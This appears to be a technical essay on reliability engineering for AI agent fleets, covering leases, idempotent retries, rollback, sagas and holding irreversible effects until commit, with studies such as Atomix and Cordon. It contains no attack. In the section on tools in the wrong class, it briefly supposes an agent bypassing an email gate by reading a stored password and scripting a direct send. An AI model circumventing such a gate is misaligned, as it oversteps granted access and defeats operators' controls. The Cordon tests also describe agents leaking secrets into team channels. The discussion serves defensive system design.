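Duplicates can occur even without a failed request if two instances receive the same task. An operator can have each instance claim a task before starting, but an instance that crashes would hold its claim forever, as some of Cursor's agents did with their lock. A *lease* is a claim that expires if the instance holding it doesn't renew it in time. The queue then gives the task to another instance.

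Model processing and slow tools make it hard to choose how long a lease should last. Suppose the billing instance takes a five-minute lease on the lamp refund and then waits six minutes for a tool. The queue assigns the task to another instance, and when the tool returns a result, both instances send a refund. The harness can renew the lease every minute while the instance is running, but not if the whole machine freezes. A longer lease makes a duplicate refund less likely but delays recovery when an instance crashes.

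For its own database, the shop can number the leases and reject any write that carries a lower number than the latest one. This number, called a *fencing token*, stops an instance from changing the ticket if it resumes after another has taken over the lease. A card processor doesn't normally check the shop's lease numbers, so both instances also need to send it the same idempotency key. If the key included the instance's name, the two keys would differ and both refunds would go through.

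The same job can also arrive as several tasks. The customer with the broken lamp wrote by chat, email and billing form. If that created three tickets, keys based on ticket numbers would allow three refunds. The shop can keep one record per item, such as "order 1182, lamp 1: refund", and have its database refuse a second record for the same lamp. An instance must create this record before it contacts the processor. If it crashes afterwards, another instance can find the record and finish the refund with the same key. If replacements use the same set of records, the database also prevents the shop from both refunding and replacing the same lamp.

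*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) similarly proposes building idempotency keys and logs of intended actions into the reusable procedures that agents call, so that the model doesn't have to manage them.

### Retries that overload a service

Safe retries can still overload a service if many instances make them at once. Suppose the order system handles 100 requests a second, and 1,000 instances retry at the same moment after a short outage. If each gives up after two seconds, about 200 succeed and 800 time out. The system may still carry out some of those 800 requests after the instances have stopped waiting, so the overload creates more writes whose outcome the instances don't know. If the 800 instances all wait exactly ten seconds before retrying, they overload the system again.

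With *exponential backoff*, each instance waits longer after every failure, for example one second, then two, then four. Instances that failed at the same time would still retry at the same time, so the harness should also randomize each wait. If the 1,000 instances spread their first retry over 20 seconds, about 50 requests arrive each second, which the system can handle.

Retries also multiply when several layers of software make them. If a network library tries each request three times, the harness calls the library three times and the model makes the tool call three times, one intended action can produce 27 requests. Li found that when a library automatically resent every failed request, the share of runs that completed the task without a duplicate fell from 72% to 50%, because the library repeated writes before the model could check anything. When the library retried only after clear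 refusals, such as "too many requests", the share stayed close to 72%.

It therefore seems best to retry only from the layer that holds the key, and to limit total retries across the fleet. If retries can't exceed a tenth of normal traffic, a struggling service receives at most 10% more requests than usual.

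## Rollback and compensation

Retrying helps an instance finish what it started, but sometimes the instance has to reverse earlier steps because a later one failed or the plan was wrong. A *rollback* returns some state to a *checkpoint*, a copy saved earlier. A *compensation* is a new action that counteracts an earlier one, such as a refund after a charge. People call both "undo", but a rollback can restore only state that the operator has saved, while a compensation can also affect systems that belong to others.

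### What each kind of rollback restores

Suppose an instance spends half an hour on a damage claim for a pallet of lamps. It edits a claim form and runs a script that converts the photographs and leaves a program running in the background. It also books a courier to collect the lamps. An employee then notices that the instance has been working on the wrong customer's claim. She can roll back its work in four ways.

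| Operation | What returns to its earlier state | What stays as it is |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the conversation | The instance's context | The form, the photographs, the background program, the courier booking |
| Restoring files | The files that the checkpoint covers | The context, all other files, the background program, the courier booking |
| Restoring the whole machine | All its files and running programs, and the context if the harness runs there | The courier booking and anything else on outside services |
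| Compensating | The courier's schedule, through a cancellation | The context, the files, the program, and the record that a booking once existed |

Restoring only one kind of state leaves the instance misinformed about the rest. If the employee restores only the files, the instance's context still describes a finished form, so the instance may build on edits that no longer exist. If she restores only the conversation, the instance finds a half-written form that it has no record of writing and may mistake it for another instance's work. Telling the instance what she restored and having it reread the form would correct both problems.

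Restoring the whole machine avoids this mismatch but can lead the agent to repeat outside actions. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that sends a bank transfer before its operator restores an earlier snapshot. The restored agent requests the transfer again but, as with other retries, the model writes the request slightly differently. This time it includes a new reference number, so the bank accepts it as a new transfer. Using the model's least random setting doesn't prevent this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text. A restored machine may also contain a single-use approval that the agent has already used. Ding and colleagues say the system has to record irreversible effects and return the stored results instead of sending the requests again.

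Research on rollback is scarce. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on persistent agents and found that 27 of them, or about 6%, offer any rollback mechanism, while 269 deal with retrieving stored state. The share with rollback was zero before 2025 and 9.5% in 2026. The 27 include systems that revert a stored fact, systems that compensate for a half-finished workflow, and systems that undo an outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues think the count for outside effects alone is almost certainly lower. They also found no work that reports how often recovery succeeds after corruption, or what it costs. Their collection doesn't cover all the literature, and it doesn't measure how many products have an undo function.

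### Claude Code's checkpoints

Claude Code lets a user restore the conversation, the files or both. According to Anthropic, each user prompt creates a checkpoint, and Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. By default, it deletes these copies about 30 days after the session last saved one. Restoring the files deletes any that Claude Code has created since the checkpoint and reverts any it has modified.

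It tracks only the changes that its own file-editing tools make. Suppose a user asks for a new refund page, and the instance does five things:

- It edits refund.py with the edit tool.
- It creates refund_test.py with the write tool.
- It deletes a folder of old templates with a shell command.
- It adds a column to the test database with another shell command.
- It starts a subagent, which edits the help page.

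If the user restores the files, refund.py returns to its old content and refund_test.py disappears. The templates are still missing, the database still has the new column, and the help page usually keeps the subagent's edit. This combination of states never existed before, and the old code may not work with the new database.

These rules have exceptions. Anthropic notes that if a shell command changes a file the edit tool has already modified in the main conversation, restoring the file can undo the shell's change too. Restoring also undoes edits made by a skill (a reusable set of instructions) that runs as a subagent in the foreground. Claude Code skips files that are links to other files and warns the user about them.

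Checkpoints are riskier when two sessions share a folder. Claude Code normally captures another session's edits only if both sessions modify the same file. If a second instance has added a function to refund.py since the checkpoint, restoring the first instance's copy would presumably remove that function. Separate worktrees prevent this. Anthropic recommends Git for permanent history. Git could also restore the deleted templates if somebody had committed them, but not the old database.

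### Sagas

Outside systems rarely offer a snapshot, so a task that spans several of them needs a way to undo each step. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed one in *SAGAS* for database transactions that run long enough to delay shorter ones. A *saga* is a long transaction split into a sequence of short ones, and other transactions can run between them. The database guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions make up for the part that ran.

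For a saga with steps T1 to Tn, each step Ti has a compensation Ci. If the fourth step fails, the full sequence is T1, T2, T3, C3, C2, C1. The shop could send a replacement lamp this way:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve a lamp | Release the lamp |
| 2 | Create a replacement order | Cancel the order |
| 3 | Book a courier | Cancel the courier |
| 4 | Email the customer | Email a correction |

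If the courier has no vans and step 3 fails, the harness cancels the order and then releases the lamp. It undoes the steps in reverse because later steps rely on earlier ones. If it released the lamp first, another instance could sell the lamp while it was still assigned to the replacement order. In a similar example for online orders, The Main Thread's *The Saga Pattern* lists no compensation for the confirmation email. That is reasonable while the email is the last step, since no later step can fail. But if an employee cancels the replacement an hour later, the customer needs a correction.

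A timeout makes it unclear which steps the harness has to compensate. Temporal's *Compensating Actions, Part of a Complete Breakfast with Sagas* registers each compensation before its step runs and makes it conditional, as in "put the bowl away if present". The shop could likewise use "cancel the courier for this order, if there is one", which is safe whether or not the booking went through. As with retries, a booking that is still pending could go through later, so the harness would have to check again once the request can no longer take effect.

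### Choosing the compensation

A model can often work out how to reverse an action, but *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) argues that operators shouldn't depend on this. Failed attempts and retries make the context longer and more confusing, so the model is more likely to make a mistake just when it has to clean up. The paper criticizes SagaLLM, an earlier system that applies sagas to agents, for using prompts to find each tool's compensation and work out its inputs. RAC works from a log, which in the shop's case would supply the exact booking number to cancel. Lyu and colleagues' CoAgent similarly has tools register their inverses in advance.

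Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, measured what happens when agents clean up after a failure by themselves. They used recorded runs from AppWorld, where agents write blocks of code that operate simulated services. A block might add an item to a cart, create an address, and then fail while placing the order. The agent receives an error, although the first two changes have already taken effect. Trofimov and Novikov replayed 200 such cases and compared the database before the failed block, after it, and at the end of the run.

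They confirmed in 145 cases that part of the block had taken effect, and could judge the outcome in 143. The agent's recovery did harm in 30 of these, and the damage remained at the end of all 30 runs. Weighted to represent all the recorded failures, the rate is 24.6%, with a range of 15.6% to 34.4%. Twenty of the harmful recoveries repeated an effect, six made a wrong new change, such as ordering the wrong product, and four deleted something. In three of the deletions, the agent emptied a shopping cart that had held items before the run began, whereas a correct rollback would have kept those items.

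These rates are weak evidence about current models. The open model gpt-oss-20b accounted for 77 of the 143 cases, most of the rest came from models released before 2025, and nearly all the confirmed cases involved one shopping service. Some of the wrong orders may also have been planning errors that would have happened without the failure. The deletions still illustrate why a compensation needs a record of which changes took effect. With a list of the items the failed block had added, the harness could have removed only those.

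An instance may know what to reverse without having permission to reverse it. *Agent libOS* (2026), a proposed runtime for agents, doesn't compensate automatically and treats any compensation as a separate operation that needs its own authorization. If the billing instance's token allows it to issue refunds for fifteen minutes, the instance can't use that token to cancel a refund an hour later, and the token may never have allowed cancellations. The operator therefore has to arrange credentials for the compensations before the saga starts.

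### When another instance has acted on the change

A saga's steps become visible to other instances as soon as they commit, so one of them may act on a step before the saga cancels it. Suppose the shop has 25 lamps and orders 20 more whenever fewer than 20 are available.

- At 10:00, instance A reserves ten lamps for a hotel, which leaves 15 available.
- At 10:05, instance B, which manages the stock, reads 15 and orders twenty lamps from the supplier.
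- At 10:10, B writes off three lamps that the warehouse found broken, which leaves 12.
- At 10:15, the hotel's payment fails and A aborts.

The correct number of available lamps is now 22, because the reservation has lapsed but the three lamps are still broken. The result depends on how A undoes its change.

| What the operator does | Available lamps on record | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restores A's conversation | 12 | Ten lamps are still reserved for the hotel |
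| Restores A's saved copy of the stock record | 25 | B's write-off is gone, and the supplier order stands |
| Restores the shop's whole database to 10:00 | 25 | B's write-off is gone, and twenty lamps will arrive without a record of the order |
| Adds ten to the current stock | 22 | The supplier order stands, though its reason has gone |

Adding ten is the best of these because it works whatever B did to the number in between. It doesn't settle what to do about the supplier order.

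In the classic database approach, undoing A also means aborting B, because B read a value that A wrote, and then aborting any transaction that read B's values. These *cascading aborts* can spread uncontrollably. Databases usually prevent them by hiding a transaction's changes until it commits. That doesn't help here, because A's reservation committed at 10:00 while A's larger task was still running. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) instead proposes leaving the dependent transactions in place and compensating only for the original one.

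They also defined when this leaves no trace. Let S be the starting state, X the history with the original transaction, its dependents and the compensation, and Y some history with the dependents alone. The compensation is *sound* if

X(S) = Y(S)

so both histories end in the same state. A sufficient condition is that every operation of the compensation *commutes* with every operation of the dependents, meaning that their order makes no difference. Subtracting three lamps commutes with adding ten, so the write-off causes no trouble. Reading the stock doesn't, because B reads 15 before the addition and would read 25 after it. Without A, B would never have ordered from the supplier, so the compensation isn't sound.

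Korth and colleagues did not always treat that as a failure. In one of their examples, a flight has 100 seats and 95 reservations. One customer reserves the last five seats, another asks for three and is refused, and the first then cancels. The flight is back at 95 reservations, but the second customer has still been refused, which they consider acceptable. In another example, a sale triggers an order to the supplier, and the customer then returns the goods. They leave it to the shop's policy whether to cancel the order. The survey *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* found that the theory of compensation still has no accepted standard form.

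### Using recorded dependencies

The shop has to find B's order before it can apply a policy to it. Korth and colleagues treat B as dependent on A if B reads a value after A has written it, A has not aborted before that read, and no other surviving transaction has changed the value in between. A harness can record the information for this test by logging, for every action, the version of each item it relied on.

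Suppose agent A's reservation creates version 8 of the stock record, and the log entry for agent B's supplier order lists "stock, version 8". If A aborts, a search for version 8 finds the supplier order. It need not find B's write-off, which came from a warehouse report and only subtracted three. A log that treats B's whole session as one transaction would flag both, because the number 15 was already in B's context when it entered the write-off. In a session with 500 actions, logging each action separately would save a lot of work.

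The search may have to continue to actions that depend on the supplier order, such as a discount that a marketing instance started because it saw the incoming lamps. Somebody has to decide from the current state whether to keep, change or cancel each affected action. The search can stop at an action that would have been the same anyway. If the shop reordered below 30 lamps, B would have ordered even without the reservation, so nobody would need to review the discount.

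The length of these chains depends on how closely instances follow each other's work. If each action leads to 0.5 dependent actions on average, undoing one means reviewing about one other (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on). If each leads to 0.9, undoing one means reviewing about nine others on average. Aborting early reduces the number to review because fewer instances have had time to react.

Dependencies also limit what one instance can safely reverse alone. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that compensating for one agent's action may require coordination with other agents that have acted since. If B is still running, the harness can add a notice to its context. If B has finished, the harness has to give the review to a new instance or an employee, with the log entry that records why B ordered the lamps.

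### What to keep from a failed attempt

Sun and colleagues address what an instance should remember after a rollback as part of what they call *semantic atomicity*. They treat an agent's related model calls, tool calls, document changes and outside actions as one unit, whose effects become visible only after the required operations and checks succeed. Otherwise, the system rolls back or compensates for the effects that it can recover. This guarantee is weaker than a database's atomicity because it does not cover effects that nobody can recover.

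ACID-Agent applies the idea to data analysis. In each unit, the agent examines the data without changing anything, runs code, and checks the result. The check combines execution errors, a review by a language model, and a measure of how much the evidence supports the agent's decisions. If the check fails, the system keeps the unit's files out of the workspace and its text out of the agent's memory, then retries up to twice. Each retry still receives the feedback from the check.

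Sun and colleagues tested ACID-Agent on KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks. With Qwen3.5, ACID-Agent scored 74.6% and Claude Code scored 64.0%. With GLM-5.2, the scores were 77.4% and 74.2%. ACID-Agent needed more than twice as many coding steps as Claude Code with both models. The results support checking and discarding steps in a private workspace, but the tasks don't test compensation for a payment or an order.

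When Sun and colleagues let failed steps stay in both the workspace and the agent's memory, the score in one of the benchmark's six domains fell from 90.0% to 78.3%. Because the experiment changed both at once, it can't show whether old files or old text in memory caused the drop. Scores in this domain also vary a good deal between runs. Claude Code scored 70.2% there in the main test but averaged 63.9% over three runs.

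If the operator restores A's conversation to 9:59, the failure is erased too, and A again knows only that the hotel wants ten lamps. It will probably reserve them and charge the same card, and the payment will fail again. ACID-Agent avoids this by discarding the failed work but keeping the reason it failed. For a task with outside effects, the instance also needs to know which effects are still in place. A's note might read: "10:00 reserved ten lamps. 10:15 hotel's card declined. 10:16 reservation released. Supplier order for twenty lamps still open, B is reviewing it. Ask the hotel for another card before reserving again."

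The harness should store this note outside the state that the rollback restores, because restoring a whole machine would erase a note kept on it. It should also store the list of approvals the instance has used and the idempotency keys it has sent there. In Claude Code, a user can restore the files, keep the conversation, and then condense the failed part into a summary, giving instructions on what the summary should contain.

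An action repeated after a compensation is a new action and needs a new idempotency key. If the hotel supplies another card and A reserves the lamps again with the old key, the stock system will return the stored result of the cancelled reservation and reserve nothing. Trofimov and Novikov found the same difficulty when they calculated what would happen if a harness recognized repeated calls by their content. It would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 cases it would also have blocked changes that the task required, for example when an agent had cleared the cart and needed to add the same product again. The harness therefore has to record that a compensation ended the earlier action.

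### Compensations that fail or cost money

Korth and colleagues require a compensating transaction to finish once it has begun, because there is no point in aborting an abort. A database can enforce this for its own records, but a courier's booking system may be offline when a shop needs to cancel a booking. Sage, a saga library on the package site Hex, by default leaves a failed compensation in the log for a developer to investigate. Its documentation also suggests notifying a team or starting a separate process that keeps retrying. A retried compensation needs an idempotency key like any other write.

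The operator also has to decide whether the earlier compensations should go ahead in the meantime. Suppose the shop wants to cancel a replacement, and the courier's system doesn't respond. If the harness cancels the order and releases the lamp anyway, a van may arrive for a parcel that doesn't exist. If it waits, the lamp stays reserved and nobody can buy it. Waiting seems better than going ahead if the delay is an hour, but not if it is a week, so a time limit makes sense. While the harness waits, the order should show "cancellation pending" so that other instances don't treat it as either active or cancelled.

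Even a compensation that works may cost more than it saves. Suppose the twenty extra lamps cost €300 and the supplier charges 20%, or €60, to cancel the order. If storing the lamps until they sell would cost €15, the shop should keep the order, even though B would not place it today. An instance that automatically reverses every dependent action would waste €45.

The order of a saga's steps also affects these costs. Suppose 5% of card payments fail and the courier charges €6 per cancellation. If the shop books the courier before charging the card, it pays for 50 cancellations in every 1,000 orders, or €300. If it charges the card first and 1% of courier bookings then fail, it pays a €0.50 fee on each of about ten refunds, or about €5.

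A compensation can itself be hard to undo. Korth and colleagues describe an airline that gives a cancelled seat to the next person on the waiting list. If the first customer changes her mind again, the airline can't return the seat without taking it from that person. The *Five-Plane* architecture therefore classifies actions in advance as compensable, partly compensable or not compensable, and requires explicit authorization for those it cannot compensate.

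## Effects that cannot be reversed

An *irreversible effect* is a side effect after which no action available to the operator, whether rollback or compensation, can restore the earlier state. Whether an effect is irreversible depends partly on who can restore what, and by when, so tools cannot be classified permanently by treating every email as irreversible and every booking as reversible.

### Five effects tested against the definition

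Suppose the email instance tells a customer that her replacement lamp is on its way when it isn't. Some mail programs have an "undo send" button, which holds each message for a few seconds before it leaves. After that, the shop can only send a correction, and the customer may already have taken a morning off to wait for the courier.

If an instance posts the password of the shop's database on a public forum, the shop can replace the password and regain control over who logs in, but it can't take back data that somebody copied in the meantime. Some secrets, such as a customer's home address, can't be replaced by the shop at all. In October 2026, Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases, disclosed that an intruder might have read passwords its customers had stored there. Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, warned users of one database service that creating a new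 password there does not disable the old one, so an intruder who had the old password could still use it.

A refundable booking can become more expensive to reverse over time, and eventually irreversible. Suppose an instance books a hotel room that it can cancel for free until Friday at 18:00 and for €40 after that. Once the night of the stay has passed, nobody can reverse the booking.

The hardest case is a deleted *volume* (a disk rented from a cloud company) when the provider still has a backup the customer can't see. Only the provider can restore the data, so whether the deletion is irreversible depends on whether asking the provider counts as an "available action". It seems safer to count only restorations that the operator can carry out itself or that another party has promised. A backup held elsewhere can also save data that the provider has deleted. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the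 systems of a $124 billion Australian fund, and copies in other regions did not prevent the loss. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) reports that the fund kept its data because it had a backup with another company.

Whether a physical action can be reversed depends on which state needs to be restored. If an instance sends a returned lamp to be crushed for recycling, the shop can restore its stock by buying an identical one, but it cannot replace the original if that lamp was evidence in a dispute with the supplier.

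| Effect | What somebody can restore | Who can do it | Until when | What stays changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent email | Nothing, once it has left | Nobody | The end of any sending delay | What the recipient has read |
| Disclosed password | Control over future logins | The operator | Any time, though the damage may grow | What others have copied |
| Refundable booking | The money, perhaps less a fee | The operator, under the hotel's terms | The cancellation deadline | The fee, and any guest the hotel turned away |
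| Deleted volume with a hidden backup | The data up to the last backup | The provider | When the provider deletes the copy | The interruption, and any newer data |
| Crushed lamp | The number of lamps in stock | The operator | While the lamp is still on sale | The evidence |

For each tool, an operator could record what a reversal restores, who has to perform it and when it stops being possible. A yes-or-no label for reversibility omits these details.

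### The output-commit argument

The main rule for irreversible effects comes from research on crash recovery. Suppose several programs exchange messages, and each saves a checkpoint from time to time. If one crashes, it restarts from its checkpoint and may lose the last few minutes of its work. Any program that acted on a message from those minutes must also roll back to keep their states consistent, as in a database's cascading aborts. But the programs can't roll back output that a customer has already received. Researchers call this the *output commit* problem. Their solution is to hold each output until the system can guarantee that it will never have to roll back to a point before the program produced it.

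The guarantee has to cover everything that the output depends on, including the work of other programs. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, give a notation for this that suits agents. They write e ⇝ s when information or state from event e influences a later event s, and e ⇝* s when the influence passes through a chain of events. The dependencies of a side effect s are then

Dep(s) = { e : e ⇝* s }

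In these terms, the rule is to release an irreversible s only when every event in Dep(s) is settled. If the system releases s while some event e in Dep(s) is unsettled, it might later undo e and then have to undo s as well, which it can't. Once every event in Dep(s) is settled, no rollback can require undoing s.

In crash recovery, an event is "settled" once the system has saved enough to reproduce it. Agents need a stricter definition, because an instance's work can also be undone when a payment fails, an employee rejects the work, or the harness selects another instance's plan. Suppose the email about the replacement lamp depends on five unfinished steps, some of them by other instances, and each has an independent 2% chance of failing. If the instance sends the email immediately, there is a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.98^5) that at least one step later fails. At 1,000 such emails a day, about 96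 customers a day would be told something that turned out to be false.

The email has to wait only until the steps it depends on have committed. CoAgent is stricter and holds an email until every lower-ranked agent has committed, including agents whose work is unrelated to it. Neither rule catches errors in committed work. If an instance misreads the address and all the steps then commit, the email still goes to the wrong address.

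### How Atomix settles a holiday booking

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that applies this rule to agents' tools. In the paper's example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then sends a confirmation email. Each tool has an *adapter*, a small piece of code that lists the resources a call reads or changes and classifies the call's effect.

| Class | Example | When the tool runs | What the agent gets back | If the transaction aborts |
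|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, sometimes at a cost | The three reservations | Immediately | The real confirmation | Atomix compensates |
| Bufferable | A change to a local file | At commit | A note that the change is staged | Atomix discards the change |
| Irreversible | The confirmation email | At commit | A note that the email is queued | Atomix discards the email |

Atomix gives each of the agent's calls an *epoch*, a number that only increases, and records what the agent reads and changes. When every call has returned, the orchestrator *seals* the transaction, which marks that record as complete. If a tool reports another read or change after that, Atomix aborts the transaction. Without the seal, another resource could be added after Atomix had found all the recorded ones ready.

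A sealed transaction still has to wait for earlier work on the same resources. Each resource r has a *frontier*, a number that the orchestrator may raise to e only after every transaction that touches r and has an epoch below e has finished. Let R(T) be the resources on the list of transaction T, and let e(T) be its highest epoch. T may commit only if

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T)

Suppose another instance began changing the customer's hotel reservation at epoch 4 and hasn't finished. The holiday booking, T, uses epochs 5 to 8, so e(T) is 8. The frontiers for the flight, the car and the email have reached 8, but the hotel's is still at 4, so Atomix holds the email. When the other instance finishes, the orchestrator can raise the hotel's frontier to 8. T doesn't have to wait for itself, because the frontier depends only on transactions with epochs below 8.

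Atomix then checks whether anything the agent read has changed. If the other instance moved the hotel dates, the agent's plan relies on the old ones, so Atomix aborts the transaction and retries it with current data. If the other instance stopped without changing anything, the booking can go ahead. The operator can add another check at this point, for example that the flight and hotel dates match. Atomix then sends the email, and the reservations become final.

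If the flight step fails, Atomix cancels the reservations it has already made, in reverse order of dependency, and discards the unsent email. The hotel may still charge a cancellation fee, which Atomix reports to the operator as unresolved. A saga that treated the email as an ordinary step might already have sent it.

Atomix doesn't hide an agent's reservations from the outside world. The hotel holds a room as soon as the agent reserves it, and may turn away another guest before Atomix cancels the reservation. Mohammadi and colleagues accept this limitation so that Atomix can work with services that have no built-in support for it.

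### The fault test

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on the retail part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles orders for simulated customers. GPT-4.1 attempted 30 tasks with each of eight methods while the test software injected a fault into each tool call with 30% probability. Some faults occurred before the action, and others occurred after it had taken effect but before the agent received the result. A run counted as a clean success only if it completed the task without leftover effects, duplicates or failed compensations.

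Atomix achieved this in 57% of tasks (17 of 30). *Checkpoint replay*, which restores saved progress and reruns the calls, achieved it in 53% (16 of 30), and the other six methods in 0% to 7%. The one-task difference does not show that Atomix recovers better than checkpoint replay, and a larger comparison of 114 runs each at a 10% fault rate also found no statistically significant difference between them. With no injected faults, Atomix succeeded in 6 of 10 tasks, so most of its failures at the higher fault rate may have come from the model.

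The collapse of the other methods seems partly specific to this benchmark. On WebArena, where agents use websites, a method that combines locks, a log and rollback achieved clean success in 48% of tasks at the same fault rate, compared with 57% for Atomix. On OSWorld, where agents use a desktop computer, the figures were 32% and 37%. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote simplified versions of the competing methods for their own test software, so the results do not measure any commercial product. They chose the 30% fault rate to stress the methods, and few real services fail that often.

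Checkpoint replay did much worse in another test, where the task included an irreversible message. Four simulated agents tried to cancel or change two shared orders and then send a confirmation, with faults between those steps. At a 30% fault rate, Atomix had no conflicts, duplicates or false confirmations in 65% of runs, compared with 25% for checkpoint replay, whose retries sent the confirmation again. Optimistic control, a lock on the whole workflow, and *try-confirm-cancel* (in which each tool makes a provisional change and later confirms or cancels it) all reached 62% or 63%, statistically tied with Atomix. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore base their case for Atomix on the other drawbacks of these three methods. Optimistic control rejected commits, the workflow lock made agents wait, and try-confirm-cancel took more code for each tool.

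### The email test

To test irreversible effects separately, Mohammadi and colleagues connected the agents to a real message service whose record nobody could erase. They ran 100 trials for each of five reasons to abort a transaction: a failed tool, a rejected plan, a stale read, a veto from the operator's check, and a timeout. They counted any email from an aborted transaction as a leak.

| Method | Leaked emails out of 500 |
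|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Atomix with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 |
| Locks, log and rollback | 0 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Every method in the comparison also delivered all 500 valid emails. This control matters, because a gate that never opened would leak nothing either.

Atomix leaked no emails, but this result follows almost directly from its design, because each trial aborted before the commit, while Atomix was still holding the email. The test shows that the prototype implements the gate correctly, but gives little evidence of how often a fleet would send a wrong email in practice. Two other methods also leaked nothing after the researchers wrote code to hold back emails. Atomix needed about 17 lines of code per tool, compared with about 50 for try-confirm-cancel and 30 for the method with locks and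 a log.

A gate becomes more valuable when several instances try alternative plans at once and the harness keeps only one. In 200 trials with two plans each, sagas sent 200 emails from rejected plans, while Atomix sent none. With sixteen plans per trial, sagas sent 3,000, or one per rejected plan, and Atomix still sent none.

The prototype is a Python program of about 2,000 lines that runs as a single process, so it can't yet coordinate instances across several machines. Its protection against duplicates after a crash has passed only unit tests. It also relies on the orchestrator to raise the frontiers correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately raised them too early, all 200 transactions committed out of order, and when they never raised them, all 200 waited indefinitely. An instance that hangs can therefore delay other instances' emails until the orchestrator stops waiting for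 it. Atomix also doesn't check whether requests are valid. It committed all 22 invalid requests in one test, and none after the researchers added a check for them.

### Staging in Cordon

Chen and colleagues' system, Cordon, also holds outside effects until commit, but it focuses mainly on where their content came from. In their example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarizes the log, writes a note, and prepares a message for the team's Slack channel. Each step looks reasonable when checked alone, but together they may send the key, or something derived from it, to everyone in the channel.

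Cordon treats the whole task as one transaction and records which results went into each later step. It applies file changes to a *shadow* copy that only the agent can see and holds the Slack message in an *outbox*. Before committing, it traces the message back through the summary to the log and checks whether the channel may receive information from that log. If so, Cordon applies the changes to the real files and sends the message; otherwise, it discards both.

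Atomix would make the holiday reservations at once and give the agent real confirmation numbers, but cancelling them might incur a fee. Cordon stages every outward-facing action, so it would not contact the hotel until the whole task had passed its checks. This avoids the fee, but the room may be gone by then. Atomix would send the Slack message as soon as all earlier work on the resources involved had finished, even if the message contained a secret, unless the operator's own final check caught it. An operator could use a check like Cordon's for that final step.

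After a crash, Cordon leaves unsent messages in the outbox. It resends a dispatched message only if there is evidence that the earlier attempt failed. Otherwise, it records the uncertainty for someone to review.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that each involved a risky combination of steps. An unprotected agent committed the violation in all 45. Versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, detected five too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the tasks around five kinds of risk that a check of the whole transaction can detect, including secrets in outgoing messages and mass deletions, so the result doesn't show how Cordon would handle other risks. Cordon had little effect on harmless work: the agent's score went from 87.5% to 90.0% on part of τ-bench and stayed at 100% on part of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks.

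### Tools in the wrong class

Both systems depend on people describing the tools correctly. When the email tool was misclassified, Atomix leaked 300 of 500 emails because its gate never closed. In another test of 200 trials, misclassification let 17 irreversible effects leak, and resource lists that were too narrow led to 66 conflicts. Lists that were too broad caused neither, but they make instances wait more often than necessary. An operator should therefore treat an unfamiliar tool as irreversible, and assume it touches everything it could, until somebody has studied it.

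A tool may not belong to a single class, since a shell command, for example, can list a folder or erase it. Cordon handles this by running the command on a copy of the files and examining the result. In one of its tests, a routine-looking helper script would have added a line to the settings that control remote logins, and Cordon blocked the change before it reached the real file. Running on a copy doesn't work for a command that contacts an outside service Cordon can't observe.

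A gate also fails if an instance can go around it. Suppose the shop's email tool holds messages until commit, but instances can read the mail server's password in a settings file. An instance could then write a short script to send its waiting message directly. The operator can prevent this by keeping the password only in the gate, as Anthropic does with GitHub tokens in its proxy.

### When the agent needs the result

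Some agents can't continue until an irreversible effect has happened. For example, if the delivery instance emails the customer to ask which address to use, it can't book a courier until she answers. Atomix would hold the email until the transaction commits, but the transaction can't commit without her answer, so the email would never be sent and the transaction would never commit.

The operator can divide the task at that point. The first transaction ends with the email, which needs only the order to be settled, and a second starts when the answer arrives. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend transactions of roughly this size, covering one phase of an agent's work rather than a whole workflow. However, the second transaction can no longer take back the question. It must also reread the order, since another instance may have cancelled it while the customer was deciding.

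Other tasks need a reference number or a guarantee from an outside service, and a provisional action can often supply that. Card processors can reserve an amount without collecting it, and airlines can hold a seat for a day. The instance gets a real reference without yet taking the irreversible step. The hold needs to outlast the rest of the task. If a seat hold expires after 24 hours and an employee takes 30 hours to approve the trip, the instance has to start again.

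If neither solution fits, the agent has to work from the note that its message is queued. It might then tell the customer "I have emailed the supplier" when the email is still queued and may never be sent. Telling the customer this is also irreversible, and it depends on an email whose outcome is unsettled. Under the output-commit rule, the harness should therefore hold the message to the customer too, or have the agent write "I will email the supplier once the order is confirmed".

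### When one of two irreversible effects fails

Suppose a transaction ends with a bank transfer to a supplier and an email announcing it. Atomix releases these effects one at a time. If the transfer goes out and the email keeps failing, Atomix can't recall the transfer, so it stops and reports which effect happened and which didn't.

Mohammadi and colleagues argue that no software between the agent and its tools can remove this problem. The services themselves would have to support a protocol such as *two-phase commit*, in which each service first guarantees that it can carry out its part and acts only after all the others have done the same. Mail servers and most web services don't support such protocols.

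The operator can still choose the order of the effects, which matters as it does in a saga. If 5% of transfers and 0.1% of emails fail permanently, sending the email first leaves about 50 of every 1,000 suppliers expecting a payment that never comes. If the email goes out after the transfer, about one in 1,000 is paid without notice, and an employee can write to that supplier later. It generally makes sense to start with the effect that is more likely to fail, unless that effect alone would do more harm than the other alone.

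### Human approvals

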